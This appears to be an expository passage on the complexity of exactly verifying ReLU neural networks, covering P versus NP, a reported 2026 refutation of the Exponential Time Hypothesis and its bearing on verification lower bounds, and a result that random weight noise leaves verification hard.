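By the same argument, a polynomial number of workers could solve every verification query in polynomial time only if P equals NP, which is still an open question. One worker can imitate p workers in about p times the time, so if they could do this, one worker could too. Since the verification problem is NP-complete, every problem whose answers are quick to check would then also be quick to solve, which is what P = NP means.

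NP-completeness alone does not imply that the time must be exponential. For that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three true-or-false terms each, and states that every algorithm for n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm's running time is a polynomial multiplied by

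2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))).

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, which the hypothesis ruled out. Anthropic published its own refutation, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

Lower bounds that assume the hypothesis have therefore lost their support, including one for neural network verification. In a version dated September 2026, Froese and colleagues used the hypothesis to show that listing a network's linear regions is essentially the best possible method when the number of inputs is the main concern. Fortnow points out that a failed hypothesis does not make its consequences false, so their conclusion may still be true, but it now needs another proof. Their NP-hardness and W-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis. The W-hardness results are evidence that no algorithm's running time can be bounded by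 a polynomial in the size of the problem multiplied by a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

The refutation does not provide a faster verifier either. Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest round trip, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same is probably true of verification queries, which have real-valued inputs and many weights.

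Queries can also stay hard when every weight is changed slightly at random. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) turns a 3-SAT formula into a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause, plus one spare. In each formula, either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment fails at least a tenth of them. The gap between the two cases grows with the number of clauses, so a small random change to every weight almost never alters the answer. No exact verifier therefore runs in polynomial expected time on every network altered in this way, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. The result covers networks that an adversary designs before the noise is added, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify.
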